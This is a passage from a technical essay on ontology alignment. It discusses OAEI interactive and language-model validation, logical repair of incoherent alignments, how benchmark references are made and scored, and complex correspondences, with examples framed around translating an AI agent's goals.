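A matcher can also present doubtful pairs to an expert. The OAEI's Interactive track measures how much this helps, using a simulated expert. The simulation checks each pair against the reference alignment and returns whether it is correct, with random errors at a fixed rate. Pour and colleagues ran each matcher ten times at each error rate and averaged the results.

Two matchers took part in 2025. ALIN accepts pairs with synonymous names by itself and submits other candidates to the expert in order of similarity. After each "yes", it drops pairs that conflict with the accepted one and adds related pairs, such as subclasses of the two matched classes. LogMap uses the expert only at the end, to filter candidates it has already found. On the Conference track, ALIN submitted between 523 and 554 pairs and LogMap submitted 246:

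| Expert's error rate | ALIN, F1 | ALIN, share of "yes" answers that are right | LogMap, F1 | LogMap, share of "yes" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expert | 0.665 | – | 0.686 | – |
| 0% | 0.790 | 1.000 | 0.723 | 1.000 |
| 10% | 0.708 | 0.560 | 0.700 | 0.698 |
| 20% | 0.635 | 0.355 | 0.683 | 0.481 |
| 30% | 0.574 | 0.236 | 0.680 | 0.385 |

Without an expert, ALIN's F1 is 0.665. A perfect expert raises it to 0.790, but an expert who is wrong 20% of the time lowers it to 0.635. At an error rate of 30%, only 24% of the expert's "yes" answers are right.

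This seems impossible for someone who is right 70% of the time, but it follows from the base rate, which is the share of submitted pairs that are actually correct. If π is the base rate and e is the error rate, then

P(correct | "yes") = π(1 − e) / [π(1 − e) + (1 − π)e]

The published shares imply that about 12% of the pairs ALIN submits on Conference are correct, or 60 out of 500. An expert with a 30% error rate says "yes" to 42 of the 60 correct pairs and to 132 of the 440 incorrect ones, so only 42 of the 174 "yes" answers (24%) are right. The "no" answers are much more reliable, because 308 of the 326 are right.

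For LogMap, about 20% of the submitted pairs are correct, so a "yes" is more useful. LogMap also gives the expert fewer chances to introduce errors. It gains less than ALIN from a perfect expert (0.037 against 0.125), but even at a 30% error rate it scores only 0.006 lower than it does without an expert. This agrees with Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues (2012), cited on the OAEI's 2018 page for the track, who found that simulated users with a 30% error rate led to the same results as no interaction.

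Expert errors do less harm on Anatomy. About 30% of the pairs ALIN submits there are correct, so half of the expert's "yes" answers are still right at a 30% error rate. F1 is 0.913 without an expert, 0.932 with a perfect one, and 0.865 with one that has a 30% error rate.

One remedy is to ask several experts and take the majority answer. If three experts each have a 20% error rate and err independently, the majority is wrong 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%, of the time. On the Conference figures, that should bring ALIN back to an F1 of about 0.71, for three times the work. But the simulated errors are random, while real experts probably make the same mistakes on the same confusing pairs, so a majority would probably help less.

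Another remedy is to ask about correspondences that are already plausible. The funder's accountant initially gives a probability of 0.4 to the reading in which AcceptedPaper includes conditional acceptances. A "yes" from someone with a 20% error rate raises that to 0.32/(0.32 + 0.12), or about 0.73. The same answer about a typical pair from ALIN's list raises the probability from 0.12 to about 0.35. An agent that checked its goal translation with people would learn more by asking them a few questions that distinguish plausible readings than by giving them a long list of unlikely candidates.

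### Language models and crowds as validators

Experts are expensive, so researchers have started to replace them with language models. The 0.665 in the table was already obtained with one. da Silva, Revoredo and colleagues (2025) explain in *ALIN Results for OAEI 2025* that ALIN now sends the same questions to ChatGPT in tests without an expert. On the Conference track's stricter reference alignment, this raised ALIN's F1 from 0.57 in 2024 to 0.65. Recall rose from 0.44 to 0.68, while precision fell from 0.82 to 0.62. This is roughly what one would expect from a fallible validator that answers "yes" or "no" to a list of mostly wrong pairs.

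On Conference, ALIN's score with ChatGPT falls between its scores with simulated experts who err 10% and 20% of the time. On Anatomy, it falls between its scores with a perfect simulated expert and one who errs 10% of the time. The comparison is only approximate, because ChatGPT's mistakes aren't random and it may have seen the public answers during training.

LogMap-LLM, which has a language model check only the uncertain pairs, reached an F1 of 0.899 on Anatomy. LogMap scored 0.912 with a perfect simulated expert and 0.893 with one who errs 10% of the time. *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* reports that LogMap-LLM placed in the top two overall on the larger biomedical tasks in 2025. For routine matching, then, a language model can do about as well as a fairly careful person, at least on public tests.

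*Crowd-OM* (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2027), a paper prepared for next year's volume of a database journal, describes another alternative, crowdsourcing, in which volunteers judge the pairs on which a matcher and the reference alignment disagree. The system mixes in test pairs with known answers, and a volunteer who gets n of m test pairs right has a trust weight of n/m. The score for a disputed pair is the sum of the trust weights of everyone who said "equivalent", divided by the total number of volunteers. By default, the system accepts the pair if this score is above 0.5.

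This formula leans towards rejection. Suppose three annotators have trust weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and the first two judge a pair equivalent. The score is (0.9 + 0.6)/3 = 0.5, so the system rejects a pair that the majority, including the most trusted annotator, accepted. Dividing by the sum of the trust weights instead would give 1.5/2.1, or about 0.71. A high threshold for acceptance is sensible when most submitted pairs are wrong, but it would be safer to set it from the base rate of correct pairs than to let it depend on the annotators' average trust.

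The system also fills in answers that follow from earlier ones. If an annotator matches A with B in a one-to-one task, the system marks every other possible match for B as "not equivalent". That saves work, though a single wrong "yes" would produce further wrong answers. Developers can correct some of these mistakes later by checking the alignment's logic.

Qiang and colleagues tested the system on 45 datasets with 100 simulated annotators. Trust weights helped most when experts made up 10% to 60% of the crowd. However, the simulated non-experts were right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing, so giving them less weight was bound to help. Real volunteers would probably be more accurate but make more similar errors.

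A crowd also interprets terms by common usage. Qiang and colleagues point out that most people would read "NCI" as the National Cancer Institute, while an Australian researcher might mean the National Computational Infrastructure. A crowd could likewise read "accepted" differently from the funder.

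## Finding and repairing wrong correspondences

Some wrong correspondences contradict the ontologies' axioms about their own classes. A program can find these errors by logic, without a reference alignment or an expert. Deciding which correspondence to remove is harder, because a contradiction usually involves more than one.

### A class that nothing can belong to

In ontology C, which belongs to the submission system, an AcceptedPaper is a submission that has passed the format check. Suppose C also has a class DeclinedPaper for submissions that reviewers turned down. Ontology A uses AcceptedPaper for papers in the programme and RejectedPaper for papers that reviewers turned down. Two axioms matter here:

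- In A, nothing is both an AcceptedPaper and a RejectedPaper.
- In C, every DeclinedPaper is an AcceptedPaper, because papers go to reviewers only after passing the format check.

A matcher proposes three equivalences:

| Class in A | Class in C | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AcceptedPaper | AcceptedPaper | 0.95 |
| RejectedPaper | DeclinedPaper | 0.70 |
| Paper | Submission | 0.65 |

To check them, a program merges the two ontologies, adds the equivalences as further axioms, and runs a reasoner, which works out what follows from a set of axioms. For any DeclinedPaper, the reasoner derives the following:

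1. It is an AcceptedPaper in C, by C's axiom.
2. It is therefore an AcceptedPaper in A, because the matcher equated the two AcceptedPaper classes.
3. It is also a RejectedPaper in A, because the matcher equated RejectedPaper with DeclinedPaper.
4. By A's axiom, it can't be both.

So nothing can be a DeclinedPaper. A class that has to be empty is called unsatisfiable, and A's RejectedPaper is now unsatisfiable too. Since reviewers do turn papers down, at least one of the correspondences must be wrong.

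This reasoning doesn't depend on what the names mean. In a set of slides, Christian Meilicke of the University of Mannheim gives the example of someone translating between English and an unknown language. They guess that "Snok" means tree and "Gavagai" means maple, then learn that nothing can be both a Snok and a Gavagai. Every maple is a tree, so at least one guess is wrong. The same test would work on an unlabelled world model, provided the model contains facts about which things exclude each other.

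### Incoherence and conservativity

An alignment is incoherent if adding it to the two ontologies makes some class unsatisfiable. The merged ontology can still be consistent, meaning that some possible situation satisfies all its axioms. The merge of A and C is consistent until someone records a declined paper, because all the axioms hold in a world without declined papers.

*Consistency Is Not Coherence* (Rovai, 2026) describes a real alignment between IES, a British vocabulary for exchanging defence and security information, and HQDM, the data model beneath the UK's National Digital Twin. Rovai drew up the 13 correspondences by hand and treated them all as equivalences. The merged ontology passed a consistency check, but 100 IES classes, including Witness and Customer, had become unsatisfiable, meaning they could have no members. Rovai traces all 100 to the correspondence between EventParticipant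 in IES and participant in HQDM. HQDM's own axioms had already made participant unsatisfiable, along with 38 of its other 228 classes. Equating a class with an unsatisfiable one makes that class and all its subclasses unsatisfiable too.

An alignment is conservative if it creates no new subclass relations within either ontology. Suppose A has a class WithdrawnPaper, whose only stated superclass is Paper. C has a class CancelledPaper, a subclass of AcceptedPaper, for papers whose authors pulled out during review. If the matcher equates WithdrawnPaper with CancelledPaper and keeps the false friend, it follows that every WithdrawnPaper in A is an AcceptedPaper in A. Nobody wrote that relation into A, and it would make the funder pay for withdrawn papers. A coherence check alone would miss this mistake, because A allows a paper to be both withdrawn and accepted, so no class becomes empty.

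LogMap made an error of this kind with IES and HQDM. It equated Event in IES, a happening that lasts for some time, with event in HQDM, an instant that marks a boundary. One consequence was that every activity in HQDM became an instant. Two versions of a 30-billion-parameter language model chose the same wrong match in Rovai's 12-question test.

A new subclass relation can be correct even if neither ontology entails it alone (OAEI, 2025). For example, if A lists PosterPaper and Paper without relating them, another ontology may supply the true axiom that every PosterPaper is a Paper. A conservativity violation is therefore a reason to check a correspondence, unlike an unsatisfiable class, which is a reason to change something.

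### Choosing what to remove

Most repair methods treat an incoherent alignment like a faulty machine. Meilicke takes this approach from Raymond Reiter's theory of diagnosis (1987), which looks for the components whose failure would explain a fault. The procedure has four steps:

1. Merge the ontologies with the alignment and list the classes that have become unsatisfiable.
2. Find the minimal conflict sets. A conflict set is a group of correspondences that together make some class unsatisfiable, and it is minimal if no smaller group within it does so.
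3. Remove at least one correspondence from every conflict set, preferring those with low confidence.
4. Run the reasoner again to check the result.

With the original three correspondences, the only minimal conflict set consists of AcceptedPaper–AcceptedPaper and RejectedPaper–DeclinedPaper. Removing the less trusted of the two eliminates the correct correspondence, RejectedPaper–DeclinedPaper, and keeps the false friend, AcceptedPaper–AcceptedPaper. The repaired alignment is coherent, but the funder still overpays.

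Removing the least trusted member of each set can also remove too much. Suppose correspondence x (confidence 0.9) conflicts with y (0.8), and y conflicts with z (0.7). The rule removes both y and z, although removing y would have been enough. *Alignment Incoherence in Ontology Matching* (Meilicke, 2011) proposes two solutions that avoid this. To find a local optimal diagnosis, the program goes through the correspondences from most to least trusted and drops each one that conflicts with those it has already kept. Here it keeps x, drops y and keeps z. A global optimal diagnosis is the set of removals that resolves every conflict with the lowest total confidence.

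The local and global methods can give different answers. Suppose A's designers add an axiom that no WithdrawnPaper is an AcceptedPaper, and the matcher gave WithdrawnPaper–CancelledPaper a confidence of 0.60. The false friend now conflicts with two correct correspondences. The local method keeps the false friend and removes both correct correspondences, which have a total confidence of 0.70 + 0.60 = 1.30. The global method correctly removes only the false friend, which has a confidence of 0.95. The extra axiom made this possible by adding evidence against the false friend.

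Finding the global optimum takes a lot of computation. The number of conflict sets can be very large, and choosing the optimal removals is a version of the hitting set problem. The decision form of that problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

### ALCOMO and LogMap

According to Meilicke, in *Home of the ALCOMO system*, his repair program ALCOMO detects every incoherence in ontologies written in SHIN(D), a logic that covers much of OWL, the Semantic Web's ontology language. He also guarantees that its repairs are minimal, meaning that restoring any deleted correspondence would bring back a conflict. A minimal repair can still delete a correct correspondence, as happened with RejectedPaper–DeclinedPaper.

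Meilicke's search saves time by finding most conflicts between pairs of correspondences with quick pattern checks and running the full reasoner only after resolving them. Even so, he warns that searching for a global optimum isn't efficient on larger problems. The guarantees apply to the method, not to every release of the software. Other researchers found critical bugs in a 2012 version, which he then fixed.

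LogMap trades some accuracy for speed. As Rovai explains, it reasons about a simplified version of the ontologies in propositional logic, which treats each class as a statement that is either true or false of a thing. The axiom "every DeclinedPaper is an AcceptedPaper" can be written in this form, so LogMap could find the conflict in the example. Axioms about relations, such as "every review has a reviewer who did not write the paper", don't fit this form. LogMap can miss conflicts that depend on them, so finding none doesn't guarantee that the alignment is coherent. The conflicts it finds are real, because simplifying only leaves information out.

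In University of Oxford figures for the OAEI's 2012 biomedical tasks, LogMap's alignment of two large vocabularies, FMA and NCI, left only nine classes unsatisfiable, or 0.01% of the total. ServOMap, another leading matcher that year, left 48,743, or 27%. LogMap did worse on IES and HQDM, where 87 classes became unsatisfiable under its 24 correspondences. That test was unusually hard because HQDM was already faulty. Rovai also used a 2021 version of LogMap with default settings.

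*Ontology Alignment Repair through Modularization and Confidence-Based Heuristics* (Santos, Faria and colleagues, 2015) also uses approximate methods for large ontologies. It checks only the relevant parts of the two ontologies and uses confidence scores to decide which correspondences to remove.

### Weakening a correspondence instead of deleting it

Deleting a correspondence also discards whatever was right about it. Rovai's orientation search instead changes the relation between the two classes. It splits each equivalence between a source class X and a target class Y into "every X is a Y" (the forward half) and "every Y is an X" (the backward half). It starts with the forward halves, replacing Y with a broader class if Y causes a problem. Then it tries the backward halves and keeps those that create neither an unsatisfiable class nor a new subclass relation.

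If A is the source, this gives the right result for the original three correspondences. Every paper in the programme has passed the format check, so "every AcceptedPaper in A is an AcceptedPaper in C" is true, and the search keeps it. The search drops the converse, which would count rejected papers as accepted. The other two correspondences remain equivalences.

But if C is the source, the search starts with the false half, "every AcceptedPaper in C is an AcceptedPaper in A". It takes the correspondences in order of confidence, accepts this one, and then has to weaken DeclinedPaper's match from RejectedPaper to Paper. It finally certifies the two AcceptedPaper classes as equivalent. The method relies on the forward direction being right, which was reasonable for Rovai's hand-made list but would be risky for a matcher's output.

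On IES and HQDM, orientation search kept eight of the 13 correspondences as equivalences and four as one-way relations, and gave the last a broader target. The result had no new unsatisfiable classes and no conservativity violations. Rovai also gave the ten class correspondences to LogMap's repair facility, which returned an alignment that was just as safe but turned every equivalence into a one-way relation, including five that could have stayed equivalences.

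Weakening a correspondence doesn't help if its target is wrong. Rovai also aligned IES with BFO, a general-purpose ontology that separates objects from processes. IES describes an object as its whole extent through space and time, which would count as a process in BFO. Matching Entity in IES to "material entity" in BFO as an equivalence emptied 101 IES classes, and a one-way relation still emptied 100. The broader classes above "material entity" lead only to "entity", which is safe but almost uninformative. The right target, "history", is on a different branch of BFO, and Rovai had to supply it himself. An agent whose new world model described objects as processes would have the same difficulty, because weakening the old match would never lead it to the right concept.

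### Coherence on the Conference track

The OAEI has checked the Conference track's alignments for both kinds of error. The latest results are the 2025 ones from Pour and colleagues, since the OAEI's list of tracks for 2026 doesn't include Conference. The counts in the table below are totals over all 21 tasks, and a consistency violation is a class that an alignment makes unsatisfiable.

| Matcher | F1 | Incoherent alignments | Consistency violations | Conservativity violations |
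|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIN | 0.65 | 7 | 107 | 111 |
| LogMap | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Matcha | 0.63 | 9 | 115 | 90 |
| Agent-OM | 0.61 | 8 | 136 | 101 |
| MDMapper | 0.58 | 3 | 39 | 81 |
| LogMapLt | 0.56 | 3 | 18 | 97 |
| LSMatch | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

ALIN has the highest F1, but a third of its alignments are incoherent. LogMap's F1 is only 0.01 lower, and none of its alignments are incoherent. F1 is therefore a poor guide to whether a program can safely reason with an alignment. Coherence is also a poor guide to how many of the correct correspondences a matcher has found, since an alignment with no correspondences would be coherent. LSMatch has the fewest violations, but its recall is only 0.41.

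Matchers tend to make the same logical errors. All five matchers with incoherent alignments made the class Rejected_Paper unsatisfiable in one of the ontologies. In another ontology, five matchers created a new, probably incorrect subclass relation between Record_of_attendance and City.

The pattern is similar on Anatomy. The only coherent alignments came from four versions of LogMap, while Matcha, which had the highest F1, produced an incoherent one.

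### What logic misses, and whether repair does harm

Reasoning can reveal an error only if the error contradicts an axiom, and many ontologies have few axioms it could contradict. Disjointness axioms are especially useful. If A didn't have one for AcceptedPaper and RejectedPaper, every class would remain satisfiable despite the false friend, and only the conservativity check would flag it. IES has 511 classes and no disjointness axioms. When Rovai added only the correspondence between its Entity and BFO's "material entity", no class became unsatisfiable. The 101 unsatisfiable classes appeared only when he added three more correspondences, which made BFO's axioms apply, so someone checking the correspondences one at a time would have approved the bad one.

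Other errors pass both checks even when the ontologies have plenty of axioms. In the earlier tie, for example, the unlabelled nodes X and Y could each match either Acceptance or Rejection. Suppose each model has an axiom that its two decisions are disjoint. Swapping the correct matches would still satisfy both axioms, so a reasoner would not detect the error.

Repair can also delete correct correspondences, as it did with RejectedPaper–DeclinedPaper. Catia Pesquita and colleagues raised this problem for reference alignments in 2013. If a repair program deletes a correct correspondence from the reference, every matcher that finds it loses precision. The F1 scores in the table come from a reference that the organisers had corrected for both kinds of violation, which could favour matchers that do their own repairs. But OAEI reports that the matchers kept the same positions relative to the string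 baselines when scored against the uncorrected reference, so the effect here is probably small.

Meilicke argues that coherence matters because an incoherent alignment always contains a wrong correspondence and causes serious problems for programs that use it. In the OAEI results in his slides, only four of 16 matchers produced coherent alignments, and making an alignment coherent meant removing about 10% of its correspondences on average. He found that repair raised precision but lowered recall a little, so F1 rose slightly.

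The argument is sound if both ontologies are correct, because true axioms and true correspondences can't entail something false, such as that reviewers never turn down a paper. But repair doesn't necessarily remove the correspondence that is wrong. The ontologies themselves may also contain errors. The problem with EventParticipant came from HQDM's own axioms, and changing the alignment only worked around it. A repair program that checks only the merged ontology could mark a reasonable correspondence as wrong because of an error that existed before the matching.

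### Repair through use

Programs can also discover errors in an alignment by using it. Euzenat has run experiments in which agents interact through an alignment, notice when an interaction fails, and revise the correspondence that caused the failure. The agents need some way to recognise a failure, but they don't need a disjointness axiom for every mistake.

Suppose the funder's program requests AcceptedPapers from the submission system and receives a paper that A's records list as rejected. The program can identify the correspondence it used to translate the request, so it can delete that correspondence or weaken it to "narrower". This corrects the false friend, which repair by confidence kept while deleting a correct correspondence.

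Random checks usually find an error sooner when it affects a larger share of cases. Of the 100 AcceptedPapers in C, 75 aren't in the programme, so checking one at random would expose the error with a probability of 0.75, if the program can look up every paper. Checking two raises the probability to about 0.94. If an error affects only 1% of papers, it would take about 300 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding it.

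Errors remain if they cause no failure that the program can detect. If A has no record of a paper, the funder will pay for it. Checking the total payment would also miss the swap between acceptance and rejection, since the total is the same either way.

Learning from failures also requires some failures to happen. The funder can ask for its money back, but an agent may take irreversible actions or seek out the cases where its translated goal is wrong.

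## How matchers are tested

Public tests let researchers find a matcher's mistakes before anyone relies on its output. Most of the scores quoted so far come from the OAEI's yearly campaigns. The weight they deserve depends on how the organisers run the tests and where they get the reference answers.

### A campaign from start to finish

Pour and colleagues describe the 2025 campaign in three phases. From 30 June to 31 July, developers tried out the test ontologies and reported errors, after which the organisers froze the data. Developers then had until 30 September to adapt their matchers, and could score them against any public reference alignment and tune them to it. Finally, the organisers of each track ran the matchers, let developers fix minor faults, and computed the scores in time for a workshop in Japan in November.

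Developers normally package a matcher so that the organisers can run it. Since 2024, developers may submit finished alignments instead if the matcher needs a lot of hardware or software, and the OAEI's Bio-ML track accepts such results "based on trust". The rules allow a matcher to behave differently when, say, the labels are in German, but forbid it from recognising a particular track, for instance by a string in a web address.

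The 2025 campaign had 12 tracks and 20 systems, and the number of systems has stayed roughly constant since 2012. Eleven systems entered the Anatomy track, two completed the Complex track, and none registered for Pharmacogenomics.

The 2026 campaign also has 12 main tracks, plus a special one on matching tables to knowledge graphs. A biodiversity track and DISO, which covers defence, intelligence and security, have replaced Conference and Circular Economy. The OAEI has tentatively scheduled the results for 30 September, but the 2025 results remain the latest full set. The OAEI's Anatomy page has a notice of preliminary results dated 25 September, but it was already there in early July, so it is probably a placeholder.

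### Where the right answers come from

Two specialists in mouse genetics, Martin Ringwald and Terry Hayamizu, supplied the first reference alignment for Anatomy, and Elena Beisswanger later corrected problems in the data. The Conference organisers made their reference alignment by hand, then extended it and removed logical violations, so it exists in several versions. Bio-ML takes its correspondences from Mondo and UMLS, which already link medical vocabularies. A matcher that used UMLS as its thesaurus would therefore be using the source of some of the answers.

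People seldom have time to compare every pair in two large ontologies. *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub* (2026) reports that, for DISO, researchers checked by hand the pairs that several matchers had agreed on and some that only one had proposed. This saves a lot of work, but the reference can't include a correspondence that no matcher proposed.

An incomplete reference can inflate recall. Suppose two ontologies have 100 true correspondences and the reference contains 80 of them. A new matcher that finds 60 of those 80 gets a recall of 0.75, although those 60 are only 60% of the true ones. If it also finds five true correspondences that every earlier matcher missed, they count as errors because they aren't in the reference.

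The DISO data that the OAEI (2026) released includes the references both before and after logical repair, so researchers can check whether repair favours some matchers. It also has a ranking task in which a matcher may reject every candidate.

### How far people agree

A reference alignment normally treats every correspondence as certain. *Conference v2.0* (Michelle Cheatham and Pascal Hitzler, 2014) instead scores each correspondence in the Conference reference by the share of a group of people who agreed with it. The group judged only pairs already in the reference, so it could reject correspondences but not add any.

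The OAEI uses these scores in two ways. Discrete scoring keeps the correspondences that at least half the group accepted and drops the rest. Continuous scoring gives partial credit. If 85% of the group accept a correspondence and a matcher gives it a confidence of 0.40, the matcher earns 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.34 of a correct answer and 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45 of a miss. The F1 scores for 2025 were:

| Matcher | Ordinary scoring | Discrete | Continuous |
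|---|---|---|---|
| ALIN | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| LogMap | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Matcha | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Agent-OM | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| MDMapper | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| LogMapLt | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| LSMatch | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The best matcher scores 0.11 higher than the worst under ordinary scoring. The gap is only 0.04 under either of the other methods, and LSMatch ties with ALIN under continuous scoring. Much of the difference between these matchers therefore comes from correspondences that people disagree about.

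The figures suggest that fewer than half the group agreed with the original reference on roughly one correspondence in five. LSMatch returns the same alignment in both cases, and its precision stays at 0.88, so it has the same number of right answers. Its recall rises from 0.42 to 0.53, so the discrete reference has only about 0.42/0.53, or 79%, as many correspondences as the original. The same calculation for the other four matchers with fixed scores gives almost the same result. ALIN found 81% of the correspondences that the group accepted, but only about a quarter of the ones it rejected.

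The scores fit two explanations. The people who made the reference may have included some doubtful pairs, or the group, like the matchers, may have relied on names and missed correspondences that take more knowledge to see.

Careful annotators disagree about matches too. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (Tordai, van Ossenbruggen and colleagues, 2011) reports three experiments in which five people judged matches between vocabularies while thinking aloud. Agreement was low in all three. The guidelines and the annotators' backgrounds affected agreement, but some of the disagreement came from poorly defined concepts.

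Agreement also depends on which pairs people see, since almost anyone would reject a match between Reviewer and Hotel. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), which tests language models as judges of matches, therefore adds harder wrong pairs to its human evaluation, including ones with similar names and false matches that had received high confidence.

### What F1 leaves out

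F1 gives precision and recall equal importance, which may not suit the user. The Conference organisers also report two variants of the general formula

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

F₂ gives more weight to recall, and F₀.₅ gives more weight to precision. ALIN has the highest F1 against the track's main reference, but its F₀.₅ is 0.63, below LSMatch at 0.69 and simple edit distance at 0.66. A user who mainly wants to avoid wrong correspondences might therefore reasonably choose edit distance over ALIN.

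F1 also gives no credit for near misses. If AcceptedPaper should match a class covering long papers, short papers and posters, a matcher that picks a class covering only long and short papers scores no better than one that picks Hotel. The OAEI's new Beyond Equivalence track therefore has a second measure, isAmong, which compares the set of classes below the right answer with the set below the proposed one. In the example, the proposed class covers two of the three subclasses and nothing else, so precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8.

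The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. On one of the track's ten datasets, LogMap scores 0.06 on ordinary F1 and LogMap-Bio scores 0.49, but on isAmong LogMap leads by 0.49 to 0.42. Credit for near misses didn't help much on industrial product catalogues, where no matcher averaged above 0.13. These catalogues often divide products in incompatible ways. The reference for one pair lists 329 equivalences and 55,573 partial overlaps.

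A test can also be stricter about relations. Bio-ML has separate references for equivalent and broader classes, so the relation a matcher has to look for is fixed in advance. *AgentMap* (2026) proposes a benchmark in which the matcher has to find both the right class and the right relation. That is closer to an agent's situation, because the agent wouldn't know beforehand whether its new model contained the old concept or only a broader one.

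Jérôme Euzenat (2007) proposed a logical remedy in *Semantic Precision and Recall for Ontology Alignment Evaluation*. Let Cn(X) be all the correspondences that follow from an alignment X together with the two ontologies. For a matcher's alignment M and a reference R,

- semantic precision = |M ∩ Cn(R)| / |M|
- semantic recall = |R ∩ Cn(M)| / |R|

In the publisher's ontology D, every Article is a Paper. Suppose the reference contains only "AcceptedPaper is equivalent to Article", and a matcher returns only "AcceptedPaper is narrower than Paper". Its ordinary precision and recall are both 0. Its semantic precision is 1, because its answer follows from the reference and D's axiom. Its semantic recall is still 0, because the equivalence doesn't follow from what it returned. The two semantic scores together fit the answer well, since it is true but not specific enough.

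However, semantic recall is unreliable for incoherent alignments. An unsatisfiable class is trivially narrower than every other class, so an incoherent alignment gets credit for any reference correspondence that says such a class is narrower than another. The alignment should pass a coherence check before its semantic recall is measured.

None of these measures reflects how much harm an error does when the alignment is used. In F1, LogMap's false match between the two "event" classes, which Rovai reported, counts as a single wrong pair, despite its effect on the rest of HQDM. To measure the harm, researchers have to run a task through the alignment. For example, two matchers might each return nine right correspondences and one wrong one. If the first matches lunch with dinner and the second matches AcceptedPaper in A with its false friend in C, they have the same precision, but only the second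 makes the funder overpay.

The International Workshop on Ontology Matching (2025) lists merging ontologies, linking data and answering queries among the uses of an alignment. Each use would need its own test data and correct answers, and a good result on one wouldn't guarantee a good result on another. The OAEI tried a query-answering track in 2014, but none of its 12 tracks in 2025 scored alignments by their performance on such a task. Pour and colleagues now suggest a workshop session on real industrial cases.

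### A plateau on the older tests

The organisers report that the best systems have made little substantial progress on the schema matching tracks and that existing methods have plateaued. Matcha had identical scores on Anatomy in 2024 and 2025, and LogMap's Conference results didn't change either. Pour and colleagues regard an F1 above 0.88 on Anatomy as at least as good as the best systems of 2007–2010, so the top score has risen by only about 0.06 since then. They observe that established developers tend to work on newer tracks instead of improving on old ones, while newcomers struggle to catch up.

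Scores did rise on several newer tracks. The best average F1 rose from 0.59 to 0.64 on Digital Humanities and from 0.26 to 0.33 on multilingual archaeology, and on the Knowledge Graph track a matcher beat the label baselines for the first time. This fits the organisers' explanation, but some of these tests are tiny. The eight Digital Humanities tasks have between 6 and 53 correct correspondences each, so one more correct match raises recall on the smallest task by 0.17.

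Disagreement about the references could also lower scores, but it doesn't explain the whole plateau. An alignment with exactly the correspondences that most of the Conference group accepted would have a precision of 1 and a recall of about 0.80 against the original reference. Its F1 would be 0.89, while the best matchers reach 0.68.

ALIN's results suggest that a new method can still raise scores on an old test. In the year its developers had ChatGPT judge candidate pairs, its F1 on Anatomy rose from 0.851 to 0.912 and its recall on non-trivial pairs rose from 0.49 to 0.70. However, ChatGPT may have seen the test's answers, which are public.

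### Whether public answers flatter the matchers

Nine of the 12 tracks in 2025 used only public references. The other three, Conference, MultiFarm and Complex, hid some of theirs from developers.

Conference allows a rough check on tuning because it has both public and blind references. All seven matchers scored higher on the original public reference than on the main blind one, by 0.02 to 0.05 in F1. Tuning could produce that gap, but so could differences between the references, since the organisers made the blind one by extending and correcting the public one. Even LSMatch, which finds little beyond identical names on Anatomy, scored 0.02 lower on the blind reference. A matcher tuned to the public reference would also partly fit the blind one derived from it, so the comparison could miss some of the effect of tuning.

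As on Circular Economy, the Conference organisers use whichever confidence threshold works best on the reference, which slightly helps matchers that vary their confidence scores.

Language models raise a more serious problem because a model may have learned the answers without the matcher's developer knowing. GPT-4 may have done so on the Conference track. New tests help only for a while. DISO, for example, is new this year, but its references are already on Hugging Face, a public site for models and datasets, so future models may learn from them.

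The organisers also have a harder time investigating a matcher when they have only its output. They could run LogMap again on altered Pharmacogenomics data, but they couldn't do that with Agent-OM, whose developers supplied finished alignments for several tracks. As more matchers call outside language models, the organisers will probably need a platform that can run these matchers, and Pour and colleagues say such a platform might require dedicated funding.

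### Right answers for a goal

Despite these problems, the field can measure its progress because people can write down the right answer for a sample of cases. A similar test for goal translation would need a set of states in the new world model, each labeled with the utility the goal's author intended. The funder could make such a set by deciding which of 20 papers in ontology B deserve payment.

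A majority vote would be a poor substitute for the funder's judgment, because a goal's meaning depends on what its author intended. The author may also have had no intention about cases that the old model couldn't describe, such as conditional acceptances. Whoever writes the test would then have to make new decisions about the goal.

People also have to understand both models to write test cases. Physicists could write them for de Blanc's temperature goal because they know the classical and the quantum account, but nobody could write them for a theory that only the agent understood. Researchers might instead test a translation method on pairs of theories that people understand, then rely on it for the new one. Agent-OM's results are a reason for caution about that last step, because its scores were uneven even on the biomedical tasks, where people wrote all the vocabularies for other people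 to read.

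## Translating data, queries and rules through an alignment

People use a finished alignment to move records, answer questions and run rules in a new vocabulary. This is hardest where concepts don't pair off, as with AcceptedPaper, which has no single equivalent in ontology B. In logical notation, the correspondence it needs is

A:AcceptedPaper ≡ B:Paper ⊓ ∃B:hasDecision.B:Acceptance

The symbol ⊓ means "and", and ∃hasDecision.Acceptance means "has at least one hasDecision link to an Acceptance". Pour and colleagues use the same correspondence to explain complex correspondences. The OAEI also counts correspondences that transform values as complex, such as converting a registration fee from dollars to euros.

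A matcher has far more candidates once it allows such expressions. If B has 100 classes and 50 properties, AcceptedPaper could match any of the 100 named classes or any of 100 × 50 × 100 = 500,000 expressions of the form "an X with a Y link to a Z". Longer expressions multiply the number again.

### Complex correspondences in the public tests

In 2025, Matcha was the only system to enter the part of the OAEI's Complex track that uses the conference ontologies without instance data. The organisers compared its complex correspondences by hand with a reference that experts had agreed on, and found none correct. All were intersections, some of two classes and some of a class with a property. The track's file format allows a class to be intersected with a restriction, such as "things that have this property", but not with the property itself.

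Some of the failure may therefore be a matter of form. The organisers tried more lenient measures on the other datasets, including two based on how much a proposed expression differs from the reference. Graph edit distance compares the two as networks of linked entities, and tree edit distance compares them as nested formulas. On three pairs of conference ontologies with instance data, Matcha's F1 was 0.40 to 0.59 on the graph measure and zero on the tree measure. CANARD, a system from the 2020 campaign, scored 0.25 to 0.35 on the graph measure and 0.26 to 0.30 on the tree measure. Matcha seems to have found many of the right parts without assembling them correctly.

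Partial credit is reasonable if a person will finish the expression, but it is less meaningful if a program will run the rule unchanged. If a matcher leaves out the Acceptance condition, the expression becomes "Paper with a decision", and the funder pays for rejected papers too.

### Broader, narrower and overlapping classes

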